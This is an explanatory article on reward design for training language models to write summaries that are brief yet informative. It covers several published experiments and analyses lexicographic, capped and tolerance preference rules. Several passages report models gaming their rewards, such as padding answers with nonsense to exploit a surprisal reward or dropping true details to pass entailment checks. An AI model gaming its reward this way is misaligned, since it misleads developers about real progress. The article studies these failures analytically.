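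Surprisal, a measure from information theory, needs neither a source nor a reference text. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unexpected tokens carry more information in this sense. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, tested rewards based on how evenly surprisal is spread through an answer. Rewarding only an uneven overall spread reduced one model's average answer from 1,500 tokens to 812, while rewarding only an even spread raised it to 7,221. Li and Xu suspect that the model was making its answers longer to exploit the reward, since long nonsense evens out the spread. Surprisal measures only how unpredictable a text is, so a string of random words scores high even though it isn't about anything.

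### Support from the source

None of the coverage measures reliably detects false statements. Developers therefore often add a check that the source entails the summary, meaning that if the source is true, the summary must be true as well. Networks trained on pairs of texts can estimate the probability of entailment.

Used alone, this check has the opposite weakness, because every additional claim is another chance to be wrong and none is rewarded for being useful. "A city has a budget" would pass, and so would a sentence copied from the article. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) warned of both outcomes in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They rewarded a summariser with the logarithm of the entailment probability, but also penalised it for drifting from a starting model that had already learned to summarise. Their main tests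 used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

With a light drift penalty, their largest model (11 billion parameters) raised the share of summaries that the network judged entailed from 64% to 95%. Average length fell from 21.7 words to 17.7. With a heavier penalty, the share was 83% and the average length 20.1 words. Copying increased only slightly. The smallest model (220 million parameters) degenerated under the heavier penalty and wrote summaries about half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model assigns a lower probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the drift penalty more effective at preventing them.

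They also examined how the summaries had become shorter, using 60 cases in which the network's classification of a summary changed between successive stages of training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something vaguer, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Both changes make a sentence less likely to be unsupported, but they also leave the reader with less information.

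Human raters nevertheless preferred the summaries from the lightly restrained model. They found that 78% captured what was important, up from 62%, and that 61% were concise, up from 35%. Much of this improvement was probably due to flaws in the training data. Earlier research had found that only about a fifth of XSum's reference summaries follow from their articles, so a model trained on them had learned to invent details, and removing those details improved its summaries. In a collection with accurate references, the same reward would remove fewer false details and more true ones. The raters also judged only 57% of the summaries to be fully supported, compared with 95% according to the network, so a developer who watched only the reward would have greatly overestimated the progress.

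*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combines two automatic metrics because each makes mistakes. One compares the meaning of sentences in the summary and the source, and the other estimates entailment. The summariser generates two very similar versions of a summary, and the pair is used for DPO only if both metrics rate the same version higher. This discarded between 27% and 37% of the pairs.

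The team scored the results with a third metric not used for labelling. BART, an older summarisation model, started at 61.9 on XSum. Training on labels from a single metric raised its score to 71.4 or 79.7, depending on the metric. Training on labels from both metrics gave 78.5 with contradictions included and 86.6 with them filtered out. A newer Llama model started at 86.1, fell to 85.0 with one of the metrics alone, and reached 88.7 with the filtered labels. On Reddit posts, however, two of the four models did slightly better without the filter.

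Agreement between metrics removes errors that only one of them makes. But both of these metrics check whether the source supports the summary, so leaving out a fact lowers neither score. When ChatGPT compared the summaries on overall quality, including informativeness, it chose the versions from before this training in seven of eight settings, giving their greater detail as the reason. Ye and colleagues regard some of that detail as excessive, and they may be right, but their labels could not distinguish excessive detail from useful detail. That would require a second metric that measures coverage.

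### Scoring conciseness instead of length

Developers usually pair a measure of information with a word count, but they can also try to score conciseness directly. *ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score the conciseness of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers a question. The judge gives the reasoning a score from 1 to 10, ignoring whether it is correct. In the main version, a wrong answer gets a reward of zero, and a right answer gets the score divided by 10.

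In their example, the question is whether to feed ducks on a partly frozen pond. Two pieces of reasoning are each 24 tokens long. The first says that the pond is frozen and insects are scarce, and recommends 200 grams of cracked corn. The second gives the same advice but cites "assorted environmental circumstances" as the reason. The judge scores the first 8 and the second 5, whereas a token penalty would treat them the same.

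The team trained a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) using several judges, and compared it with models trained under a token penalty of adjustable weight. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks, and length is relative to the starting model.

| Training | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 100% |
| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 12% |
| Judge: GPT-4.1 mini | 49.3% | 34% |
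| Judge: GPT-4.1 nano | 47.3% | 95% |
| Token penalty, weight 0.9 | 23.2% | 14% |
| Token penalty, weight 0.6 | 43.5% | 35% |
| Token penalty, weight 0.2 | 49.3% | 44% |

At about an eighth of the original length, the model trained with a judge was twice as accurate as the one trained with a token penalty. This advantage shrinks when the token penalty is mild. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 25.8% to 18.9%, a loss the averages don't show. When the team repeated the experiment with a second starting model, average accuracy fell from 50.9% to 46.7% and length fell to about a quarter of the original.

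The abstract of *ConciseRL* combines results from two versions of the reward when it reports a gain of 7.5 points on the hardest mathematics problems with up to 3.6 times fewer tokens. The main version gained the 7.5 points with half the tokens. The other version, which rewarded conciseness and accuracy separately, used 3.6 times fewer tokens, but its accuracy was 2.2 points below the starting model's.

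The choice of judge affects output length much as the weight of a token penalty does, although Dumitru and colleagues present their score as having no settings to tune. Depending on the judge, the final length ranged from 12% to 95% of the original. With GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest judge, reasoning on school mathematics problems became almost twice as long as before, which the team attributes to noise in the judge's scores. They also report that their training raised the conciseness score from 4.5 to 7.1, while a mild token penalty that cut length roughly in half raised it only from 4.75 to 5.5. This supports the distinction between brevity and conciseness, but the judge that gave these scores also supplied the training reward. The comparison therefore favours their method, and accuracy at equal length is better evidence.

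A judge that reads only the output can detect repetition and padding, but not missing information. In mathematics, checking the final answer partly makes up for this, because reasoning that skips a necessary step is more likely to end in a wrong answer. A summary has no final answer to check, so a conciseness score for summaries needs to be paired with a measure of information, just as a word count does.

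## Two summarisation experiments that moved from one measure to two

Two companies have published worked examples of weighing brevity against information content, each to demonstrate its own training service. Anyscale, which sells a platform for running AI workloads, published *Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data on Anyscale* on 21 August 2024. In it, Wang, Hegde and Hakhamaneshi (2024) trained a news summariser with DPO, using labels that depended on both word count and answers to questions. *Reward-Driven Summarizer*, from Fireworks, which hosts and fine-tunes language models, starts with a reward for length alone and adds further measures one at a time. Fireworks gives no date for it, but its sample article is about an explosion in July 2025, and a copy was online by that September.

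Wang and colleagues write that a model trained only to prefer shorter summaries over-optimises and produces extremely short ones with little information. This follows from the argument from deletion, but they report no such training run. Fireworks did train on length alone, but shows only one output from that stage.

### Anyscale: word count and five questions

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. They chose it because it was already weak by 2024 standards, so any improvement would be easy to see. They asked it to summarise each of 20,000 CNN articles in at most two sentences, and sampled ten summaries per article with enough randomness to make them differ.

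A larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. Its instructions were to ask about important points that a two-sentence summary would include, and to avoid minor details and anything answerable from common knowledge. The same model, acting as judge, then answered the questions using only each summary. It could reply "Unsure" if the summary did not contain the answer, which should reduce lucky guesses. The number of correct answers was the measure of information content.

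To label a pair of summaries of the same article, a program applied this rule:

- If both summaries answer at least three of the five questions, or if they answer the same number, the shorter one wins.
- Otherwise, the one that answers more questions wins.

A 30-word summary with three right answers therefore beats a 60-word summary with five, but would lose if it had only two. Wang and colleagues stop counting right answers at three because a summary should not contain everything in the article.

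They trained in two rounds. The first used pairs of summaries written by the original Mistral model. For the second, the newly trained model wrote new summaries, which the program labelled by the same rule. Without these new summaries, DPO would keep training on the starting model's mistakes, even after many of them had been corrected. They measured success by the win rate, the share of summaries that ranked above the original model's under that rule. The second round made the summaries much shorter and raised the win rate by more than 10%.

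Wang and colleagues compared these models with a supervised fine-tuned model and with GPT-4o, which they did not train further. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the chosen summaries without using the rejected ones. The fine-tuned model answered slightly more questions than the original model, but its summaries were also slightly longer. When GPT-4o was asked for two sentences, its sentences were much shorter than Mistral's and it answered fewer questions, so the team also asked it for three and four sentences. In a plot of correct answers against summary length relative to article length, the DPO models had a better trade-off than GPT-4o.

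The comparison with GPT-4o gives the trained models an advantage. GPT-4o was given only the number of sentences to write, whereas Mistral had learned from the labels which facts the judge's questions tended to cover and how many facts the judge needed. The result shows that a small model can learn this rule well, but readers weren't asked whether they preferred its summaries to GPT-4o's.

The judge that labelled the training pairs also evaluated the trained models. Wang and colleagues chose this design because, they argued, an evaluation should measure what the training rewarded. They also considered word counts and right answers harder to game than a language model's general rating of quality. Using the same judge tests whether training worked, but it can't reveal errors in the judge, since a summariser that learns to exploit those errors gets a higher win rate.

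### Failures that the judge missed

Some failures showed up only when people read the outputs. Some summaries began well, then continued with an invented conversation between users or repeated a sentence over and over. Others switched into Chinese or added a web link. The judge often didn't penalise these texts because they still contained the relevant facts.

The word count only partly protects against such endings. A rambling summary loses to a shorter one if both answer three questions, but it beats a clean summary that answers only two. Wang and colleagues therefore separately counted summaries longer than the article and summaries with unusual characters. Neither final model produced either kind in the evaluation set. However, neither count would include a summary with a fluent but irrelevant ending if it was still shorter than the article.

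The failures became more common when β was too low or the learning rate too high, and the learning rate had the larger effect. The team tried β at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, and got the highest win rate at 0.03. A β of 0.01 gave a similar win rate, but more of the 200,000 summaries sampled from that model were invalid. The team also tried LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. It gave a lower win rate and made the model much more prone to these failures.

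### Three articles before and after training

Wang and colleagues published outputs for three articles, about a swim, a fraud and a day of football. The table gives the word counts, treating anything between spaces as a word, and the number of questions the judge marked as correctly answered.

| Article | Original model | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim | 75 words, 2 of 5 | 71 words, 3 of 5 | 38 words, 4 of 5 |
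| Fraud | 83 words, 4 of 5 | 68 words, 3 of 5 | 32 words, 3 of 5 |
| Football | 69 words, 1 of 5 | 77 words, 2 of 5 | 99 words, 5 of 5 |

The first article is about Diana Nyad, an endurance swimmer who gave up an attempt to swim from Cuba to Florida after 60 hours in the water. The questions cover the distance, her hours in the water, the reason the swim ended, the number of her earlier attempts and what she hoped to achieve. The original summary answers only the questions about the hours and the reason. Its last 20 words are praise, and it includes a claim that people hailed her as a hero, which isn't in the article. The first round of training replaced the praise with the facts that this was her fourth attempt and that she wanted to inspire others. The second round added the distance and cut the length by almost half.

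The final version begins "Diana Nyad's 60-hr swim across Straits of Florida ended due to jellyfish stings" and continues in fragments joined by semicolons, with "&" for "and". This style accounts for much of the shortening. Writing "60-hr" instead of "60 hours" saves a word if the program counts by spaces, but it is hardly quicker to read. The summary ends with seven words about Nyad's world record, which answer none of the five questions. The model doesn't see the questions when it writes, so it has reason to include any fact that might come up.

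Other studies that penalised length found the same clipped style. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trained a model to summarise passages for a second model acting as the listener. The more heavily the team weighted a length penalty, the more telegraphic the summaries became, with changes in sentence length, word length and the share of function words such as "the" and "of". Penalising surprisal instead changed the style much less. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a summariser for job advertisements that produced terse notes only when the length penalty had a high weight. The team had trained the reward model on complete job descriptions, which they suggest may have kept the text well formed at lower weights.

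The answer key for the Nyad article contains a mistake, which Wang and colleagues point out. One question asks how many attempts she had made before this one. This was her fourth, so the answer is three, but the key lists four. The judge correctly answered three from both trained models' summaries, so each summary lost a mark. With the right key, the two summaries would score four and five.

The mistake also raised GPT-4o's score from three to four. Its three-sentence summary describes this as her fourth attempt, but the judge answered four from that summary, which matched the wrong key. The judge gave different answers to the same question from summaries that contained the same fact. The right key would not have changed any comparison between these summaries, because all three scored at least three with either key. A wrong key matters most when it lowers a summary's score from three to two,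 since the summary can then lose to a much longer one.

The fraud article shows that the rule allows some loss of information. The original summary explains that the fraudster, who had posed as a vicar, gained the trust of charity volunteers by falsely claiming to have cancer and manic depression. Both trained models leave this out, though some readers may well have wanted it, and answer three questions instead of four. Three is still enough under the rule, so it favours the shorter text.

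With the football article, the summary grew longer because the original summary had too little information to reach three right answers. The final summary answers all five questions but runs to eight sentences, although the prompt asked for two at most. It also states that Asamoah Gyan scored twice for Sunderland, when according to the article Jordan Henderson did. None of the questions concerned that match, so the summary got a perfect score despite this error. The examples show that the rule can't detect a false statement that the questions don't cover, though three selected examples can't establish how often this happens.

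### Fireworks: four rewards in turn

Fireworks used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as Mistral's model. The prompt specified one fluent paragraph of at most 50 tokens with the four most important facts, and ranked length above coverage and coverage above fluency. The sample article is about an explosion that killed three sheriff's deputies at a training facility in Los Angeles County. Before the reinforcement learning, the model wrote past the limit until a 100-token cap cut it off mid-sentence.

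#### The length gate

The first reward was 1 for a summary of up to 50 words and 0 for anything longer. Fireworks describes the limit in tokens, but its code counts words by splitting the text at spaces. After training with this reward, the sample output was "An explosion at an LASD training site killed 3 deputies" (LASD is the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department). According to Fireworks, the model had learned that very short summaries could get very high rewards.

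A summary of exactly 50 words would have earned the same reward. Deleting words from a summary already under the limit does not change its reward, so the premise that deleting any word raises the reward is false here. If training uses GRPO and every summary in a group is under 50 words, the model learns nothing about length from that group.

A gate can still push outputs some way below its limit, because their lengths vary. Suppose the limit is 50 words and lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 words. A model that averages 45 words exceeds the limit 31% of the time, so training favours its shorter outputs. At an average of 30 words, only about 2% of outputs exceed the limit, so training barely favours shorter ones. This effect could explain an average of 30 words, but is unlikely to explain an average of 10.

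The ten-word output may therefore be due to chance, to the prompt's emphasis on length, or to the way training changed the model while it was still learning to pass the gate. One sample isn't enough to tell which. It does show that a summary with one fact can pass the gate even when the developer asked for four. The output is also far from empty, since it would make a good headline. The example isn't evidence that rewarding extreme shortness produces it, because the model wasn't rewarded for extreme shortness.

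#### Shared words with the article

Fireworks then kept the gate but replaced the flat reward with ROUGE-L recall against the article. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. The sample output begins "Three LASD deputies dead explosion at SEB training place, maybe accident with explosives" and ends with "waiting sheriff talk more". SEB is the Special Enforcement Bureau of the sheriff's department.

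The output contains more of the facts than the headline did, but it is barely grammatical. The reward doesn't directly explain this. The article has roughly 400 words, so a 50-word summary can reach a recall of about 12% by copying the article's first 50 words, which are grammatical. The sample has only 25 words and is far from the maximum reward, which suggests that longer training might have led to copying instead.

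*Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) trained a model to play patients in counselling conversations, rewarding it for drawing on particular parts of its prompt. When the reward covered only one part, such as the counsellor's question, many replies closely mirrored or copied that part. The study also trained a version on length alone, but rewarded it for closeness to a target length, so it doesn't test what happens when shorter replies always earn more reward.

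#### Key facts and fluency

For the third stage, Fireworks compared the summary with a list of four key facts instead of the whole article. The sample output opens with "Three LASD deputies died in a likely accidental blast at SEB facility" and continues with three short sentences about the agencies that responded, the officials' condolences and the wait for details. It reads much better than the previous one. Fireworks also claims that this stage produced far fewer invented details, but gives no count.

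A person or a much larger model has to write such a list for every article, and Fireworks acknowledges the cost. Anything on the list also counts as important. One of the four entries here is mainly about officials who offered condolences, so the summary includes them. A reader limited to four facts might have preferred the time or place of the explosion.

The last stage added a fluency score from GPT-2, a small, old language model. Fireworks describes the combined reward as a weighted average of fluency and recall, but the code takes the square root of their product. The sample output, which begins "An explosion at LASD's SEB facility killed three deputies during explosives training", has 47 tokens by Fireworks' count and 36 words by the method in its code, so a text that just passes the 50-word gate could easily exceed 50 tokens.

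The article doesn't support this final sentence's claim that training was under way. It says only that the deputies were handling explosives at a training facility. Fireworks lists the "training context" among the output's strengths. Both "training" and "explosives" appear in the key facts, so the mistake isn't penalised.

The demonstration uses one article and prints one output per stage, so it shows how a developer might build up a reward but doesn't establish what each reward does. The improvement from stage to stage could partly reflect which outputs Fireworks happened to sample or chose to print. Measuring the effects would require scoring many outputs from each stage on the same scale.

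### A measured baseline trained on length alone

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) provides such a measurement for summaries that another model reads. Reasoning models tend to get worse as their working text grows, so Cao and Xie interrupt a model every 4,096 tokens while it works on a mathematics problem. A second model summarises most of what the first has written, and the first then continues from the summary and the last 128 tokens. They train only the summariser.

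Their reward for information content uses no questions or reference summaries. Before training, they store several of the solving model's continuations from its full text. They then check how probable these continuations are when the model is given the summary instead. If the summary omits something the model needs, the continuations become less probable and the reward falls. A second term subtracts a fixed amount whenever a summary reaches its limit of 512 tokens.

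To find out what each term contributes, Cao and Xie also trained a summariser with the length term alone. They tested it on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each.

| Summariser | Summaries that hit the limit | Median length in tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.6% | 502 | 55.3% |
| Untrained, asked for fewer words, with a limit of 1,024 tokens | 31.8% | 513 | 54.6% |
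| Trained on the length term alone | 1.7% | 139 | 48.1% |
| Trained on both terms | 24.5% | 419 | 59.3% |

The summariser trained on length alone almost always stayed within the limit, but the solver did worse with its summaries than with those of the untrained model. The solver also did worse than the 53.4% it scored when it worked through each problem without interruption or summaries. Training the summariser on both terms raised the solver's score to 59.3%. This gain does not seem to come from cutting off fewer summaries, because a looser limit and a request for fewer words (second row) brought no improvement.

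This is direct evidence that shortening without a measure of information can harm the reader. It is also relevant to the Fireworks example. Cao and Xie's length term works like a gate, because it applies the same penalty to every summary that hits the limit and none to the others. Yet the median length fell to little more than a quarter of the limit. A flat reward can evidently push outputs further below its threshold than the bell-curve calculation suggests, although the reason isn't clear.

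Summaries of 139 tokens are still several sentences long, so the experiment doesn't show a collapse to nearly empty text. The length-only training lasted 40 steps, half as many as the full version. A reward that kept rising with every deleted word would be a harsher test. The loss is also specific to mathematics, where a missing intermediate result can make the rest of the work useless. Readers of a news summary might mind less if the same proportion of facts were missing.

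### Pairs with similar coverage

Neither company's rewards measure whether a summary is true. Adding such a measure can lead a model to drop details, as it did in the experiment by Roit and colleagues. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (March 2026), Liu, Ni and colleagues address the loss of detail when they select the preference pairs. Their task is to summarise a patient's hospital stay from the medical records.

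They sampled eight summaries for each prompt and split each into claims. A checking model then marked every claim as supported by the records, contradicted by them, or not addressed. If these numbers are a, b and c, and n is their total, the score of a summary is

$$U = a - 3b - 0.5c + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties}$$

where the penalties are for repetition and for comments about the summary itself. The term with n rewards each claim up to the twelfth, whether or not it is true, and so discourages very short summaries.

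A pair entered the training data only if the chosen summary scored at least 2 points higher than the rejected one and the two differed by at most six claims. The rejected summary also had to contain at least one contradiction that the checker had marked with high confidence, and the chosen one could contain very few. Of 2,160 prompts, 1,513 yielded a pair.

Suppose one summary makes 14 claims, of which the records support 12 and contradict two, and another makes five, all supported. The first scores 12 − 6 = 6 for accuracy and 3 for coverage, a total of 9. The second scores 5 for accuracy and 1.25 for coverage, a total of 6.25. The longer summary scores higher despite its errors, but Liu and colleagues would discard the pair because the two differ by nine claims. If they had divided the accuracy score by the number of claims and ignored coverage, the shorter summary would have scored 1.0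 and the longer one 0.43, and the pair could have taught the model to say less.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on pairs selected without the coverage term, the limit on claims or the penalties. In these pairs, the chosen summaries had on average 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, whereas with the full method they had 0.1 more. GPT-4o, which was not used for the labelling, then judged the trained models' output on 120 prompts from 20 other patients.

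| Training pairs | Claims contradicted | Supported claims per summary |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.6% | 12.0 |
| Random pairs and labels | 10.2% | 11.6 |
| Selected for accuracy, without controls | 8.6% | 12.4 |
| Selected with the full method | 7.4% | 13.1 |

The controls helped on both counts and also reduced repetition, which was about five times as common without them. But the model trained without controls didn't collapse, and it made slightly more supported claims than the untrained one. A tilt of 1.6 claims per pair encourages omission far less than a rule under which the shorter text always wins. Because the team removed the coverage controls and the repetition penalties together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

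The results for their main model also show how much a judge can overstate the improvement of a model trained on its labels. Contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the checker that had labelled the pairs, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues caution that the two judges saw different evidence, so their scales aren't directly comparable, but the smaller improvement is the safer figure. The checker was a poor judge of single claims in any case, since only about 29% of its high-confidence contradictions were real. The method depends on comparing whole summaries, in which many such errors average out.

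Two researchers who work on medical text compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model for accuracy in 56 of 100 judgements and the original in 18. For keeping important information, they preferred the trained model in 47 and the original in 20. The trained model's summaries were also 16% longer. On records from 1,000 further patients, with a tighter output format, the number of claims stayed the same and the gain in accuracy was smaller. The share of contradicted claims fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, according to GPT-4o.

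The limit on claims is loose, since six claims are about a third of a typical summary here. It also treats all claims as equal, so mentioning a routine blood test counts as much as mentioning a heart attack. When choosing which version of the model to keep, Liu and colleagues also rejected any whose summaries averaged less than 95% of the original length. This minimum suits hospital records, where the aim was accuracy rather than shorter text. A developer who wants brevity can't use it, and has to decide how much information a shorter summary may lose.

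## Rules that put one measure before the other

A developer can limit how much information a shorter summary loses without deciding how many words a fact is worth. The simplest way is to rank the two measures, so that information settles some comparisons and length settles the rest. Rules of this kind divide the comparisons differently:

- A strict lexicographic order compares information first, and length only if both outputs have exactly the same information score. Dictionaries sort words this way, turning to the second letter only when the first letters match.
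- A gate is a pass-or-fail condition, such as a minimum information score. An output that passes beats one that fails. Among outputs that pass, the shorter wins, and two failures tie.
- A capped lexicographic rule also compares information first, but information above a set level, the cap, no longer counts.
- A tolerance rule favours the more informative output if the gap in information exceeds a margin, and the shorter output otherwise.

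Suppose a judge tests four summaries of the budget story with five questions. The summaries have 60, 30, 20 and 5 words, and answer 5, 3, 2 and 0 of the questions, respectively.

| Rule | Summaries by word count, best first |
|---|---|
| Strict lexicographic order | 60, 30, 20, 5 |
| Gate at three right answers | 30, 60, then 20 and 5 tied |
| Cap at three right answers | 30, 60, 20, 5 |
| Tolerance with a margin of one answer | 60, 20, 30, 5 |

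The gate and the cap give different results only for summaries with fewer than three right answers. This matters early in training, when a model's samples may all fail the gate. They then tie and the model learns nothing, whereas under the cap a summary with two right answers still scores higher than one with none. Using length to break ties between failures would rank the 5-word text above the 20-word one and teach a model that rarely passes to write less.

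Evaluations also use gates, sometimes on length instead of information. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, trained a summariser of Reddit posts using a version of DPO that weights some tokens more than others. They had GPT-4o compare its summaries with the base model's on 256 posts, but counted any summary over 48 words as a loss. They credit the practice to Stiennon and colleagues, whose limit was 48 tokens, which is somewhat fewer than 48 words.

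A length gate keeps a judge's bias toward long answers from rewarding a model that exceeds the limit, but it also makes the win rate harder to interpret. A model that wins 60% of the judged comparisons but exceeds the limit in a fifth of its summaries has a win rate of about 48%. Li and colleagues report a lead of 8.6 percentage points over the next best method, but the win rate alone doesn't show how much of that lead comes from better summaries and how much from fewer summaries over the limit.

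### Strict order and fine-grained scores

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the strict order for training. The model maximises the first reward, then maximises the second as far as it can without lowering the first. If the first reward is information content, length matters only when choosing between equally informative texts.

The more finely the developer measures information, the less often that happens, and the worse the strict order is at keeping summaries short. Suppose two summaries each have a 60% chance of answering any given question, independently of each other. With five questions they tie 25% of the time, so length decides a quarter of the comparisons. With 100 questions they tie only 6% of the time. With a score that has many decimal places, such as an entailment probability, they practically never tie, so length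 has almost no influence and the reward favours long texts, as it does when a developer rewards information alone.

A cap solves this by creating ties. With five questions and a cap at three, the same two summaries tie 52% of the time. The lower the cap, the more length matters. A cap at five has no effect, so the rule is the strict order. If the cap is zero, every summary ties on information and the rule rewards only shortness.

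Ranking objectives predates language models, and *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) traces it to planning research in the 1970s. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) added a cap on the main objective, using the example of a donkey standing between two plates of food. If the donkey walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, and because it can't bear to lose either, it stays where it is and starves. With the cap, food counts only up to the amount the donkey needs to stay alive, and the best plan is the one that provides this amount while losing the fewest plates. The paper points out that a secondary goal is useful only if the main goal has several best solutions, which the cap ensures.

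*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the general form of these rules. Each objective's score u, except the last, is replaced by min(u, τ), where τ is the threshold, and the objectives are then compared in order of importance. In summarisation the last objective is brevity, so that objective alone never stops rewarding shorter summaries.

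They also found that the usual algorithms for such orders, which are variants of Q-learning, perform very poorly in most cases. Q-learning estimates the value of each step from the value of the steps that may follow, and thresholds make that calculation invalid. DPO and GRPO avoid this particular difficulty when they compare whole summaries.

Instead of using a cap, a developer can sort information scores into bins, for example by treating every accuracy from 0.60 up to 0.70 as equal. A summary in a higher bin then beats one in a lower bin, however high the scores, and the shorter summary wins within a bin. The bin edges are arbitrary, though, so a 20-word summary with an accuracy of 0.699 would lose to a 90-word summary with an accuracy of 0.701.

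### The "three of five" rule as a single score

Anyscale labelled its summaries by preferring the shorter of two if both had at least three right answers or the same number, and otherwise the one with more right answers. This rule is equivalent to the capped lexicographic order with the cap at three.

To prove this, let c be the number of right answers and let k = min(c, 3). The capped order compares k first, then length. Any two summaries fall into one of these cases:

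1. Both have at least three right answers. Then k is 3 for both, and the shorter wins.
2. Both have the same number of right answers. Then k is again equal, and the shorter wins.
3. The numbers differ and at least one is below three. The summary with more right answers then also has the higher k, so it wins.

The capped order therefore gives the same winner as Anyscale's rule in every case. The order can also be written as one number:

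$$S(y) = M\cdot\min(c(y),\,3) - |y|$$

where |y| is the length in words and M is any number greater than the maximum length. If two summaries differ in k, the one with the higher k gains at least M from the first term and loses less than M from the second, so its score is higher. If they have the same k, the first terms cancel and the shorter summary has the higher score.

With M at 1,000, a 39-word summary with three right answers scores 2,961, a 40-word summary with five scores 2,960, and a 10-word summary with two scores 1,990. Because a summary's score doesn't depend on its rival, the rule can't rank summaries in a circle. If one summary outscores a second and the second outscores a third, the first also outscores the third.

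For DPO the choice of M makes no difference, since every M above the maximum length produces the same labels. For GRPO it matters a great deal. Suppose a group contains four summaries, none of which may exceed 99 words:

| Summary | Advantage with M = 100 | Advantage with M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 words, 3 right | +0.54 | +0.97 |
| 30 words, 3 right | +1.36 | +1.03 |
| 20 words, 2 right | −1.09 | −1.01 |
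| 10 words, 2 right | −0.82 | −0.99 |

With the larger M, a 60-word summary gets almost the same advantage as a 30-word one. Once every summary in a group has at least three right answers, M cancels out and length alone determines the advantages.

Reinforcement learning also raises the average score, which can rise even when shorter summaries contain fewer facts. Cutting one word raises the average if it lowers the expected value of k by less than 1/M. If M is 100, cutting 20 words from each summary therefore raises the average even if it loses one right answer in every six articles. Facts take strict priority over words when comparing any two summaries that the judge has already scored, but not when a model generates a summary without access to the questions.

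### Why a tolerance rule can run in a circle

Judges make mistakes, so a developer may not want a gap of one percentage point in accuracy to outweigh 50 extra words. A tolerance rule seems to take care of this. Suppose the margin is 0.10 and the judge has scored three summaries:

| Summary | Words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.60 |
| B | 30 | 0.68 |
| C | 40 | 0.76 |

A beats B, because the gap of 0.08 is within the margin and A is shorter. B beats C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.16, which exceeds the margin, so C beats A. None of the three is best, and no single score can reproduce these labels. The same circle arises with coarser scores, for example among summaries with two, three and four right answers when the margin is one question.

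Economists had long assumed that anyone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption because people can't perceive very small differences. His well-known example is a row of 401 cups of coffee, each very slightly sweeter than the one before. Someone who likes little sugar can't tell neighbouring cups apart but clearly prefers the first cup, with one cube of sugar, to the last, with five.

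Luce called preferences of this kind semiorders. A semiorder contains no circles, because the coffee drinker has no preference between neighbouring cups. A circle becomes possible when a second measure, such as length, decides between outputs that count as equal on the first.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied this combination, which he called a lexicographic semiorder, and reported that people's choices between specially designed gambles could run in predictable circles. According to Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, early replications supported Tversky, but more recent research has questioned the strength of the evidence. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's statistics did not allow each participant to have a different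 true order of preference. In four further studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the circles predicted by a variant of the rule. Whether people often choose this way doesn't matter for a labelling program, which applies the rule exactly every time.

DPO can't learn a preference from such a circle. The Bradley–Terry model behind it gives each output one score, and the margin m is the difference between two scores. In the circle, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The loss −log σ(m) is convex, so its average over three margins that add up to zero is lowest when all three are zero. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit therefore gives A, B and C the same score. The loss stays at 0.69, its value before training, and the model's relative preference among the three doesn't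 change.

The harm can be worse when the data contain only part of the circle. Suppose the model's samples vary little in length, so the developer compares A with B and B with C but never A with C. Every label then favours the shorter summary, and after a round of training the model writes mostly summaries like A. In the next round, these may lose to 10-word summaries with an accuracy of 0.52, because the difference is again within the margin. A developer who trains in rounds on fresh samples, as Anyscale did, could lose 0.08 of accuracy each round, and no single comparison would show the total loss.

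One remedy is to measure the tolerance from the best output in a group instead of from each rival. Tercan and Prabhu call this a slack. They illustrate it with a journey that may be at most 20% slower than the fastest possible one, whereas a fixed threshold would be 30 minutes. They report that *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaced fixed thresholds with slacks.

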